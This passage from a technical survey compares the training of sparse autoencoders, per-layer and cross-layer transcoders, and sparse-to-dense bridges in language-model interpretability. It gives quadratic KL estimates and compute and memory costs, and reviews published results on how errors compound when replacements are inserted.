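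Shrinkage, the tendency of a sparsity penalty to make feature activations too small, can't explain this error, because Karvonen tested a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty. The nature of the error is still unclear. In most settings, the repairs left at least half of the cross-entropy gap, and that remainder may have a more complex cause.

### A quadratic estimate of the KL divergence

The methods above still run the upper blocks on the SAE's output. Gradients at the clean activations a can also be used to estimate the KL divergence without an intervened pass, but a first-order estimate is zero for every SAE error. This estimate multiplies the error, e = â − a, by the gradient of the KL divergence at a. The divergence is zero at a and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on sparse activations, derives the same result at a model's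 final layer. First-order methods such as attribution patching therefore need a different measure of the output.

The second-order term does not vanish. Let p(y) be the clean probability of token y, and let g_y be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the activation. After the error, the log probability is approximately

log p(y) + g_y · e + ½ eᵀH_y e,

where H_y is the matrix of second derivatives. The KL divergence is the average fall in log probability, weighted by p(y). Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the average of g_y is zero, which removes the first-order term. For the same reason, the average of H_y equals minus the average of g_y g_yᵀ. This leaves

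KL ≈ ½ · Σ p(y) · (g_y · e)².

The average of g_y g_yᵀ is called the Fisher information matrix. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that reversing the arguments of the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term, so their order matters only for larger errors.

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the activation is the log of their ratio, the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities are 0.1 and −0.9. The probability-weighted average of these gradients is zero, and that of their squares is 0.09, so an SAE error of e in the activation produces a KL divergence of about 0.045e². If the error moves the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, this estimate is 0.0096 and the true value is 0.0109. If it moves them to 0.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.22 and the true value is 0.37. If it moves them in the other direction, to 0.99 and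 0.01, the estimate is 0.26 and the true value is 0.14.

A real model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a separate backward pass for each would take far too much compute. Sampling reduces this to one backward pass. The program runs a clean pass, draws one token at each position from the model's predictions, and runs a backward pass from the log probabilities of those tokens. This gives a gradient g at every layer. For each layer's SAE, the program computes ½(g · e)², which on average equals the quadratic estimate. The tokens have to come from the model's predictions, because the actual next tokens in the text give the right average only if the model's predicted probabilities match how often those tokens occur.

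The target model's computation is 2 full-pass equivalents per step for all layers together, compared with 34 for separate interventions in a model with 32 blocks. No gradient has to pass through the model again, because g does not depend on the SAE. A program could also store g on disk next to each activation and use the pairs to train any number of SAEs, which would double the storage.

But the estimate is noisy. In the example with two tokens, a draw has a 90% chance of picking the likely token and giving 0.005e², nine times too low, and a 10% chance of giving 0.405e², nine times too high. Drawing more tokens reduces the noise, but each extra draw needs another backward pass.

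Attention lets errors at different positions in a text affect the same prediction. To include their combined effect, the program has to sum g · e over all positions before squaring, which again requires whole texts in order. Squaring at each position separately permits shuffling but ignores how errors at different positions reinforce or cancel each other.

How well the approximation works depends mostly on the size of the errors. In the 303 ablations on Pythia-410M, a measure of this kind predicted the ranking of the KL divergences almost perfectly, but each ablation removed only one feature. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relies on the approximation when fine-tuning a language model, where the error stays small because the change in the output starts at zero and the learning rate is tiny. A new SAE starts with a very large error, so a quadratic loss would suit the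 end of training better than the beginning. It would probably also need to be combined with squared error. Otherwise the SAE could drift in directions that have no effect near the clean activations, far enough that they begin to affect the output.

### Training with gradients

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) came close to training SAEs this way. They first checked how well the size of a perturbation predicts its effect on the next-token loss. The correlation was weak, and the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with the perturbation's direction. A first-order estimate predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and at later layers. It works because the next-token loss on real text, unlike the KL divergence, usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean activations.

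They then used the gradient to choose which features a TopK SAE keeps active. A standard TopK SAE ranks features by their activation zᵢ. A gradient SAE ranks them by

zᵢ · (1 + β · |dᵢ · g|),

where dᵢ is the feature's direction, g is the gradient of the next-token loss and β sets the gradient's influence. The second term approximates how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off. The training loss is still squared error. Olmo and colleagues kept the gradient out of it because they found that including it tended to be "unstable and expensive".

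Training a gradient SAE at the middle layer needs an estimated 1.5 full-pass equivalents per step, compared with 2 for end-to-end training, and a single full backward pass would provide the gradients for SAEs at every layer. On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs damaged the model's predictions slightly less than standard TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were inactive, compared with 43% for standard SAEs and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to the model's activations increased the probability of the tokens most associated with that feature by over five times as much as with standard SAEs. The SAEs trained on only about 14 million tokens, so it's unclear whether the modest gain in prediction would last through a full-length run.

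This still does not test the quadratic loss, which would weight the error itself. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, wrote out the Fisher matrix for a layer's activations and pointed out that squared error ignores it. But they did not compute the matrix in their experiments, and they left training objectives that use it to future work. The arithmetic shows that the method needs little compute, but its effect on trained SAEs is still unclear.

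### Local losses in the largest releases

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a local loss to train an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five sixths of the way through the model. When they varied the dictionary size and held the number of active features fixed, local squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law, so SAEs with lower squared error also had predictably lower KL divergence.

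That result supports local training, but only within one type of SAE. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small raised next-token loss less than ReLU SAEs did. The law also did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features after training. Even with 16 million features, inserting the SAE raised GPT-4's next-token loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

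Gao and colleagues needed SAEs of many sizes to fit their scaling laws, and a local loss allows all of them to train on the same stored activations, without GPT-4 running alongside. This is a more likely reason for choosing a local loss here than the extra passes through the model that an output loss needs, which are not enough to explain the choice. An SAE this late in the model needs about 0.83 full-pass equivalents per step with a local loss and 1.33 with an output loss, a ratio of only 1.6. Training 16 million features also takes a great deal of computation, which would bring the overall ratio closer to 1.

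Reuse matters even more when a release covers every layer. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to the news digest Endigest's summary of the announcement, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data. The first Gemma Scope stored 20 PiB, about a fifth as much.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs at three sites in every layer, with two dictionary widths and two levels of sparsity. That makes 12 SAEs per layer, or 744 for the 62 layers of the largest model. One clean pass supplies local training data for all of them. With an output loss and one intervention at a time, each SAE would add about one full-pass equivalent on average, for an estimated total of 750 full-pass equivalents per step.

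McDougall and colleagues therefore trained on squared error first and fine-tuned only "a select few" SAEs with a KL term. They used Karvonen's method with one addition, a weight β that sets how much the KL term counts relative to squared error:

fine-tuning loss = (‖a − â‖² + αβ · KL) / (1 + β).

With β = 1, this is Karvonen's loss. Separately, the computation for the multi-layer models in the same release grew with the square of depth, because their features can write to every later layer. Code that skips inactive features reduced this to roughly linear growth. Intervened passes have no such shortcut, because every block has to run.

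SAE releases in 2026 continued to cover whole models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual loss of squared error plus a sparsity penalty. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the deepest of which has 64 layers. Alibaba Cloud gives the training budget as 0.5 billion tokens.

At that scale, even a short fine-tune can take more computation than local training. One clean pass per token can supply local training data for SAEs at all 64 layers, whereas fine-tuning one SAE per layer, with a separate intervention for each, takes the equivalent of 66 full passes per token. Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens therefore takes an estimated 3.3 times as much computation in the target model as local training on the full 0.5 billion. When the fine-tune uses 5% as many tokens as local training, the two take equal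 computation in a model with 18 blocks, and the fine-tune takes more in deeper models.

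## Transcoders that replace every MLP layer

A transcoder is trained to compute an MLP sublayer's output from its input, using a few active features, so it can take the MLP's place. An SAE only represents the activations at one point in the network, not how the network computes them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace features through MLPs in a way that does not depend on a particular input.

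A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. At layer l it computes

aˡ = σ(Eˡxˡ), ŷˡ = Dˡaˡ,

where xˡ is the MLP's input, aˡ holds the feature activations, ŷˡ approximates the MLP's output yˡ, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. The usual local loss is ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. One clean pass supplies every xˡ and yˡ, and a model with L layers needs L encoder matrices E and L decoder matrices D.

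When a concept persists through many layers, each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it, which clutters any diagram of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

ŷˡ = D¹ᐟˡa¹ + D²ᐟˡa² + … + Dˡᐟˡaˡ,

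where Dᵏᐟˡ carries features from layer k to layer l. The loss is still local, with the squared errors summed over all layers.

### A decoder for every pair of layers

Features at the first layer need L decoder matrices, those at the second need L − 1, and those at the last need one. The total is L(L + 1)/2, which is also the number of block evaluations needed for one intervention at every layer. The local loss avoids the intervened passes, but the number of decoder weights still grows with the square of the depth.

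In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. With 65,536 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million weights. The estimates below use the same width and feature count per layer and vary only the number of layers.

| Layers | Decoder matrices | Weights, cross-layer | Weights, per-layer |
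|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 20.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 32 | 528 | 75.2 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 96 | 4,656 | 638 billion | 25.8 billion |

Cross-layer transcoders for a model with L layers have (L + 3)/4 times as many weights as per-layer transcoders, which is 4.75 times as many at 16 layers and almost 25 times at 96. Deeper models are usually wider too, so in practice the number of weights grows even faster with depth.

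Training requires memory for gradients and optimizer statistics as well as weights. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by five research groups, found that the weights can be stored in 16 bits, but that the running statistics of the Adam optimizer generally need 32. Adam keeps two statistics per weight, so the weight, its 16-bit gradient and these statistics take 12 bytes in total. For the 16-layer example, that is an estimated 245 GB, compared with about 2.5 GB for the target model. Training therefore takes at least four H100 graphics processors with 80 GB each.

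The transcoders also take a lot of computation. As in an SAE, each decoder weight takes three multiplications per token and each encoder weight takes two. The total is 59 billion multiplications per token, or about 60 full-pass equivalents of Llama-3.2-1B. Intervening separately at each of the 16 layers would take only 18 full-pass equivalents in the target model, including the clean and backward passes. A simple implementation of the decoders therefore takes more computation than the intervened passes that the local loss avoids.

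However, most of those multiplications are by zero. In the run by Draye and colleagues, fewer than 100 features were active per token after a third of training. If a program looks up only the decoder vectors of active features, the decoder's forward pass needs an estimated 2 million multiplications per token instead of 18 billion. Their library switches to this method automatically once few enough features are active. The lookup removes nearly all the quadratic growth in computation, but every decoder weight still has to be in memory.

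The extra decoders improve the result. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 outperformed per-layer ones even with about the same number of weights. Ameisen and colleagues found them better or comparable, depending on the metric, for the same training compute. The advantage was smaller on an image model, where *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy for both types.

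Cross-layer decoders can also make a circuit look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) uses a toy model with a known mechanism to show that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. Common sparsity penalties can favor this representation.

### Clean inputs in training, altered inputs in use

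During training, each encoder reads activations from the clean pass. Once transcoders replace every MLP, only the first encoder still reads clean activations. Each later encoder reads a residual stream that contains the errors of the earlier transcoders, as happens when SAEs are inserted together.

Suppose a feature at layer 2 becomes active when its input exceeds 9.5. The original MLP at layer 1 supplies 10, but its transcoder supplies 9, so a 10% error at layer 1 switches the feature off. This problem never appears during training, because the feature always receives the original MLP's 10.

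Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model runs on inputs unlike those in training and that its errors can compound. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In the image-model study, accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

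To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each layer's error in a clean pass and adding it back as a constant. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but part of the computation runs through error terms that no feature explains. The replacement score is the fraction of the input tokens' influence on the prediction that passes only through features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a score of 0.617 on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, so about 38% of the influence passed through at least one error term.

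### Training through the replacement

The direct remedy is to train the transcoders as they will be used, with each one's input depending on the outputs of the earlier ones. The pass runs to the end, and the loss is the KL divergence from the clean predictions. All the interventions share one pass, so a step again needs at most 3 full-pass equivalents at any depth. The intervened pass can also skip the original MLPs, which account for about 83% of the multiplications in a block of Llama-3.2-1B. For the 16-layer cross-layer example, training this way would add an estimated 5% to the computation with a simple implementation of the decoders.

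The greater difficulty is organising the work. As with any output loss, stored, shuffled activations are no longer enough. The layers also have to run in order. Suppose the features are split across several processors. With a local loss, they can combine their results for all layers in one exchange. In a replacement pass, they would need an exchange after every layer, because the next encoder needs the combined result.

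Lindsey and colleagues tried a short version of this on GPT-2, using Karvonen's mixed loss with all the transcoders inserted at once. These were per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the share of variance the transcoders left unexplained rose only slightly, from 22.6% to 23%. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and the researchers did not pursue the method. Draye and colleagues trained on the replacement score itself and got unstable, noisy results.

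The score may be lower because the two measures use different inputs. The KL divergence was measured with errors passing from layer to layer, whereas the replacement score is computed with clean activations restored at every layer. A transcoder that has adapted to errors from earlier transcoders may do slightly worse without them.

Replacement training may be easier when the transcoders have less to learn. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders that learn only the difference between a base model's MLPs and a reasoning model's. The replacement model keeps the base MLPs and adds an adapter to each. If the two models are similar, the replacement starts training close to its target, so later layers receive smaller errors.

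### End-to-end transcoders under three settings

Bushnaq and colleagues provide the clearest test of what replacement training does to transcoders. They needed a fair comparison for their parameter decomposition method, which trains on the output, so they trained transcoders with the same KL loss. The target was a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The transcoders had 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, and training took one of three forms:

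- With clean inputs, transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each encoder reads the original model's residual stream.
- With propagated errors, transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each encoder reads the altered residual stream.
- With single-layer replacement, a transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model stays intact.

In the first two forms, all the layers share one intervened pass. The third needs a separate pass for each layer, which doubles the compute per step to an estimated 6 full-pass equivalents in this four-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder in the first two forms, but only per-layer transcoders in the third. They then tested every transcoder in all three settings and measured the increase in next-token loss.

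Per-layer transcoders did well in the setting they were trained in, where the smallest increase in loss was 0.18 with clean inputs and 0.32 with propagated errors. In the other setting, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, and those trained with propagated errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Overall, a mismatch between the training and test settings made the increase 3 to 20 times as large.

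Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders overfit their training objective. When trained with propagated errors, a transcoder learns both to imitate its MLP and to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders. For example, if the first transcoder always returns 90% of the correct output, a later one can learn to add the missing 10%. It still adds the 10% when given a clean input, which makes the result too large. Training on clean inputs also allows compensation, because the loss depends only on the final prediction. Two transcoders can make errors that cancel in the sum even though neither receives the other's output, whereas a local loss would penalise both errors.

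Transcoders trained one layer at a time, which do not learn to compensate for each other, were the most robust. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing one layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when replacing all four, so errors still built up over just four layers. The compute needed for this form of training grows with the square of depth.

Other measurements also favour local losses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from different random seeds and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained with a local loss and 0.44 for those trained with the end-to-end KL loss. For cross-layer transcoders, it was 0.61 and 0.35 respectively. The end-to-end transcoders scored lower than the locally trained ones when a language model had to pick out the text that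 didn't belong with the others. These results reflect the alternative-pathway problem from end-to-end SAEs, which is stronger here because every layer can adapt to every other.

The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings. This increase varied less across settings than the transcoders' did, but it was not always smaller, since clean-input transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by 0.23 in their own setting. These results all come from one small model. In a deeper model, errors would have more layers in which to build up or cancel.

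### Transcoders with few connections

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders also take one another's outputs as input, but they do so to limit how many earlier features each feature depends on. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature typically depends slightly on thousands of earlier features. A sparsely connected transcoder learns which few of these connections to keep.

The residual stream is a sum, so the influence of an earlier dictionary u on a later dictionary d can be written, in simplified form, as a matrix of connection strengths V = E_d D_u, with one entry for each pair of features. A mask M of zeros and ones removes most of these entries:

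ã_d = σ(Σᵤ (M ⊙ V) ãᵤ),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the sum runs over all earlier dictionaries. The program has to compute this layer by layer, since each ã depends on the ones before it. The masked pass takes its attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model, and SAEs cover the attention outputs.

Each training step also includes an ordinary pass, which runs the same dictionaries on clean activations. The loss penalises poor reconstruction in either pass, differences between the masked and ordinary passes, and open connections. The ordinary pass is meant to limit compounding errors and alternative pathways.

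The method's author reports that memory prevents it from scaling to large models. With F features per dictionary and L layers, each mask and each matrix V has F² entries and the number of pairs grows as L², so the total grows as F²L². With 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, the masks between the transcoders alone would need about 515 billion entries, 25 times the number of weights in the cross-layer transcoder.

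The proposed way to shrink the masks is to train without them at first, record which features tend to be active together, and then keep only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature. Even with 1,000 per feature for every pair of layers, the masks in the example would shrink to about 8 billion entries. For V, memory would grow only with F² if the program stopped gradients from flowing back through earlier activations, because it would no longer have to store every matrix until the backward pass. A later suggestion is to compute connections only between features that are active on the current token. This saves far more, but the masked pass then needs the ordinary pass to determine which features can be active, so it no longer works as a standalone replacement.

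The only reported experiments used Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but levelled off before matching ordinary transcoders, because errors compounded even with every connection open. Many features stopped activating during training. The same happened in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of sparse connections.

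### Fewer decoder weights

Several proposals reduce the number of decoders directly. In the incremental transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues tested, all features that write to a layer share one decoder matrix:

ŷˡ = Dˡ(a¹ + a² + … + aˡ).

This design needs only L decoders and takes the same computation as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. On GPT-2, it performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of weights. Adding a linear connection from input to output made it comparable to full cross-layer transcoders. A second design, which gave each feature the same decoder at every layer with a learned scale and offset for each target layer, did no better.

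Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, another form of sharing. Each feature would keep one decoder vector, and a linear map shared by all features would translate it from layer to layer. In the 16-layer example, 120 maps of 2,048 by 2,048, with about 0.5 billion weights in total, would replace 16 billion decoder weights. This would reduce the transcoder's total from 20.4 billion weights to an estimated 4.8 billion. The number of maps would still grow with the square of depth, but each map is 32 times smaller than the decoder matrix it replaces.

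Low-rank factors can also reduce the number of weights. *fmxcoders* (2026) applies them to crosscoders, dictionaries whose features are shared by several layers, on the grounds that separate weights for each layer learn the same features repeatedly. The number of weights grows in proportion to depth in a crosscoder but faster in a cross-layer transcoder, so low-rank factors would remove more weights from the transcoder. However, the transcoder may also need more of the flexibility that is lost with them.

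Each feature could also write to only a few layers. With a limit of four, a 32-layer model would need 122 decoders instead of 528. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that covers only two neighbouring layers of a chess model and needs three decoders. The paper attributes this choice to limited compute and to those layers seeming the most interpretable.

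### The largest models so far

Zhuo and colleagues kept all the decoders and made them faster to use. Their transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base has 32,768 features at each of 36 layers, for an estimated 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the target model. It activates exactly 360 features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. The hardest middle layers received up to 14 each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average because earlier features already write to it.

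A fixed number of active features makes it simple for processors to exchange only those features. On 128 graphics processors, this and a different division of the weights among the processors cut the time for a batch of 8,192 tokens from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. The new division accounted for much of the gain on its own. At that speed, the full 3.2 billion tokens would take an estimated 39 hours, or about 4,900 processor-hours.

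| Target model | Transcoders | Features | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | 65,536 per layer | 300 million | 17 hours on 8 H100s |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer, projected | 2 million in total | 1 billion | 210 H100-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | Cross-layer, projected | 5 million in total | 3 billion | 3,844 H100-hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer | 32,768 per layer | 3.2 billion | About 4,900 processor-hours (estimate) |
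| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer | 30 million in total | 16 billion | Not published |

Ameisen and colleagues made the two projections, assuming that the processors would reach half their maximum speed. They also trained the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose size is not public.

Zhuo and colleagues say that the quadratic growth of the decoder kept them from adding more features. Doubling the number of features would reduce the unexplained variance from 27% to 24%, but would give the transcoder an estimated 188 billion weights.

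Per-layer transcoders have been trained on much larger models than cross-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five sets, each covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B, took about 140 hours on an H200, a newer processor, or 28 hours per set. For Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, the model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists single-layer transcoders for every model up to 27 billion weights, but cross-layer transcoders only for those with 270 million and 1 billion.

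## Sparse models bridged to dense ones at every layer

A transcoder replaces a model's MLPs but leaves its attention sublayers unchanged. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, whose November 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers came up earlier, tried to cover both. They train a second complete transformer, with nearly all weights set to zero to make its workings easier to trace, and tie it to a dense model at every sublayer. Training includes output losses at every sublayer, so the computation per step grows with the square of depth.

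### Transformers with few connections

In a dense transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to all the numbers in the residual stream, while in a weight-sparse transformer it reads and writes only a few. After each optimizer update, the training program keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls to the target over the first half of training. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. The hope is that so few connections leave little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

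Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that still does the task when all the others are fixed at their average activations. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar next-token loss. The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP detects the opening quote and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

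These results concern sparse models trained on their own. They help explain an existing dense model only if the sparse model works in the same way, and similar predictions don't guarantee that. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of an already trained model sparse while preserving performance, and on GPT-2 the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only 40% to 50%. If circuits can change that much when training starts from the original model, a sparse model trained from scratch needs a tighter constraint than good performance to match the dense model's circuits.

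### The bridge losses

A bridge connects the residual streams of the dense and sparse models at one location. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a function that keeps only the largest activations. Its decoder converts them back with another linear map. Each attention and MLP sublayer has one bridge before it, so a model with 4 blocks has 8 bridges. Gao and colleagues compare a bridge to an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual stream. An ordinary SAE's features only have to describe the dense activations, but with bridges, the sparse model must also compute each set of features from the previous set.

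Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse residual streams at the entrance to sublayer i, in clean passes on the same text. With encoder fᵢ and decoder gᵢ, the first loss is

local bridge loss = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)],

where NMSE is a normalized squared error. One clean pass of each model supplies everything it needs.

The other two are output losses. Let y be the dense model's clean predictions. Let Sᵢ stand for running the sparse model from sublayer i to its predictions, and Dᵢ for doing the same in the dense model. Then

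dense-to-sparse loss = Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ))),

sparse-to-dense loss = Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ))).

The sparse model also keeps its ordinary next-token loss.

Each term in these two sums requires a hybrid pass that starts in one model and finishes in the other. Suppose the crossing is at the fifth of the 8 locations, halfway up. In the dense-to-sparse direction, the dense model runs sublayers 1 to 4, the encoder converts the result, and the sparse model runs sublayers 5 to 8 and makes the prediction. If the dense model copies the quote type to the end of the string in its upper half, but the sparse model does so in its lower half, then the sparse model's upper half reads the quote type from a position where the dense model has not yet put it. The prediction gets worse and the KL divergence rises.

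In the opposite direction, the sparse model runs sublayers 1 to 4, the decoder converts the result, and the dense model finishes. This pass produces poor output if the sparse model has not yet computed something that the dense model's upper half relies on. Together, the two directions push the sparse model to compute the same intermediate results as the dense model at the same depth.

### Mixtures with one switch

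Gao and colleagues write that they would ideally train on every possible mixture of the two models, with each layer taken from one or the other. They count 2^L mixtures, where L is the number of sublayers, so a 4-block model with 8 sublayers has 256. The losses above use only the mixtures in which the pass switches models once. That leaves 8 hybrid passes in each direction, including one that takes only the token embeddings from the other model.

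They call this "the first order approximation" of the ideal, where "first order" refers to the number of switches. The approximation leaves out mixtures with two or more switches, and nothing in the method bounds the loss on those. Every hybrid pass runs in full through all the nonlinear functions, and its KL divergence is exact. A first-order Taylor expansion would instead use gradients from a clean pass to estimate the effect of each switch.

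An obvious way to check whether one sparse sublayer does the same job as its dense counterpart is to put it in the middle of the dense model. The KL terms never cover this test, because it takes two switches, one into the sparse model and one back. The second bridge would also receive activations that carry the first bridge's error, although in training each bridge receives only clean ones. Transcoders trained on clean inputs did much worse in this situation. The local bridge loss gives some protection by keeping each bridge's error small.

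With only 4 blocks, the ideal of running the full set of mixtures would take an estimated 510 sublayer evaluations if mixtures share the work they have in common: 2 for the first sublayer, 4 for the second, and so on up to 256 for the last. That is about seven times the 72 evaluations that the one-switch passes need in both directions together. With 32 blocks, the full set would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ evaluations.

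Training could instead use one random mixture per step, which takes about one pass at any depth. But a random mixture of two 32-block models switches between them about 31 times. If each switch lost 2% of the useful signal, only about half would reach the end. Using a single switch limits each pass to the error from one bridge, which probably gives a clearer training signal.

### Counting the hybrid passes

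The clean passes supply every dᵢ and sᵢ, so each hybrid pass needs to run only from its crossing to the end. With 8 sublayers, the hybrid passes take 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 sublayer evaluations per direction. The estimates below treat attention and MLP sublayers as equal amounts of work.

| | 4 blocks | 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayers | 8 | 64 |
| Possible mixtures | 256 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Sublayer evaluations in one full pass | 8 | 64 |
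| Sublayer evaluations per direction | 36 | 2,080 |
| Full-pass equivalents per direction | 4.5 | 32.5 |

Intervening once per block in a 32-block model would take the equivalent of 16.5 full passes. Bridges take about twice as many because each block has two crossings, and running them in both directions doubles the total again.

The backward passes differ between the two directions because the dense model is frozen while the sparse model and the bridges are trained. In the dense-to-sparse direction, the gradient runs back through trainable sparse sublayers, which takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. It stops at the encoder because only the frozen dense model lies below. Each hybrid pass needs its own backward pass, as with other intervened passes.

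In the sparse-to-dense direction, the gradient first runs back through frozen dense sublayers, which takes about as much work as the forward pass. These backward passes can't be merged either. Each gradient then updates the decoder, enters the sparse model at sᵢ, and continues back through trainable sublayers. The gradients can be merged there because all the hybrid passes share the same clean sparse pass. Separate sweeps would go back through 28 sublayers in total in the 4-block model and 2,016 in the 32-block model. A merged sweep adds no extra work, because the sparse model's next-token loss already requires a backward pass through the same sublayers.

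| Work per training step, in full forward passes of each model (estimate) | 4 blocks | 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, forward | 5.5 | 33.5 |
| Dense model, backward | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| Sparse model, forward | 5.5 | 33.5 |
| Sparse model, backward | 11 | 67 |
| Sparse model trained alone, forward and backward | 3 | 3 |

The bridge losses therefore multiply the sparse model's work by 5.5 at 4 blocks and by 33.5 at 32 blocks. These factors exclude the dense model's work.

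### Summed or sampled

These totals assume that every training step includes every crossing. The appendix formulas support this, since they sum over all locations. The main text says only that the hybrid passes convert activations "at various single locations", which would also fit sampling a few crossings per step.

The released code does not show how the bridges were trained. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* lists two bridge models and code for running models and viewing circuits, but no code for training bridges, and its entry for exact training settings is still marked as to be done. The page for one of the released models, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, describes the code as "lightweight inference code".

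Sampling one random crossing per direction on each step would cut the sparse model's work at 32 blocks from an estimated 100.5 passes to 4.5. At 4 blocks the reduction would be smaller, from 16.5 passes to 4.7, and computing the full sum is practical. Sampling suits this method because all the crossings train the same sparse weights. Each bridge would receive a KL gradient only occasionally, but the local loss would still train every bridge on every step.

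### The separate cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This estimate is for a sparse model trained alone, with one forward and one backward pass per step, so it excludes any compute for bridges or hybrid passes.

Most of the computation in bridge training comes from multiplying by zero. *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a replication posted by the user asher577 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs a two-layer sparse model 1,024 numbers wide with a dense model 128 numbers wide. Only 1 in 64 of the sparse model's weights is nonzero. The blocks of the two models contain roughly the same number of nonzero weights, but the sparse model's matrices have 64 times as many entries, and a standard program multiplies all of them. At 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, the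 same reasoning gives a factor of 1,000.

Skipping the zeros is difficult on current processors. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, the units built for large blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, so skipping the zeros means using the slower units. Gao and colleagues found that this is faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. The hardware also supports a regular pattern with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed.

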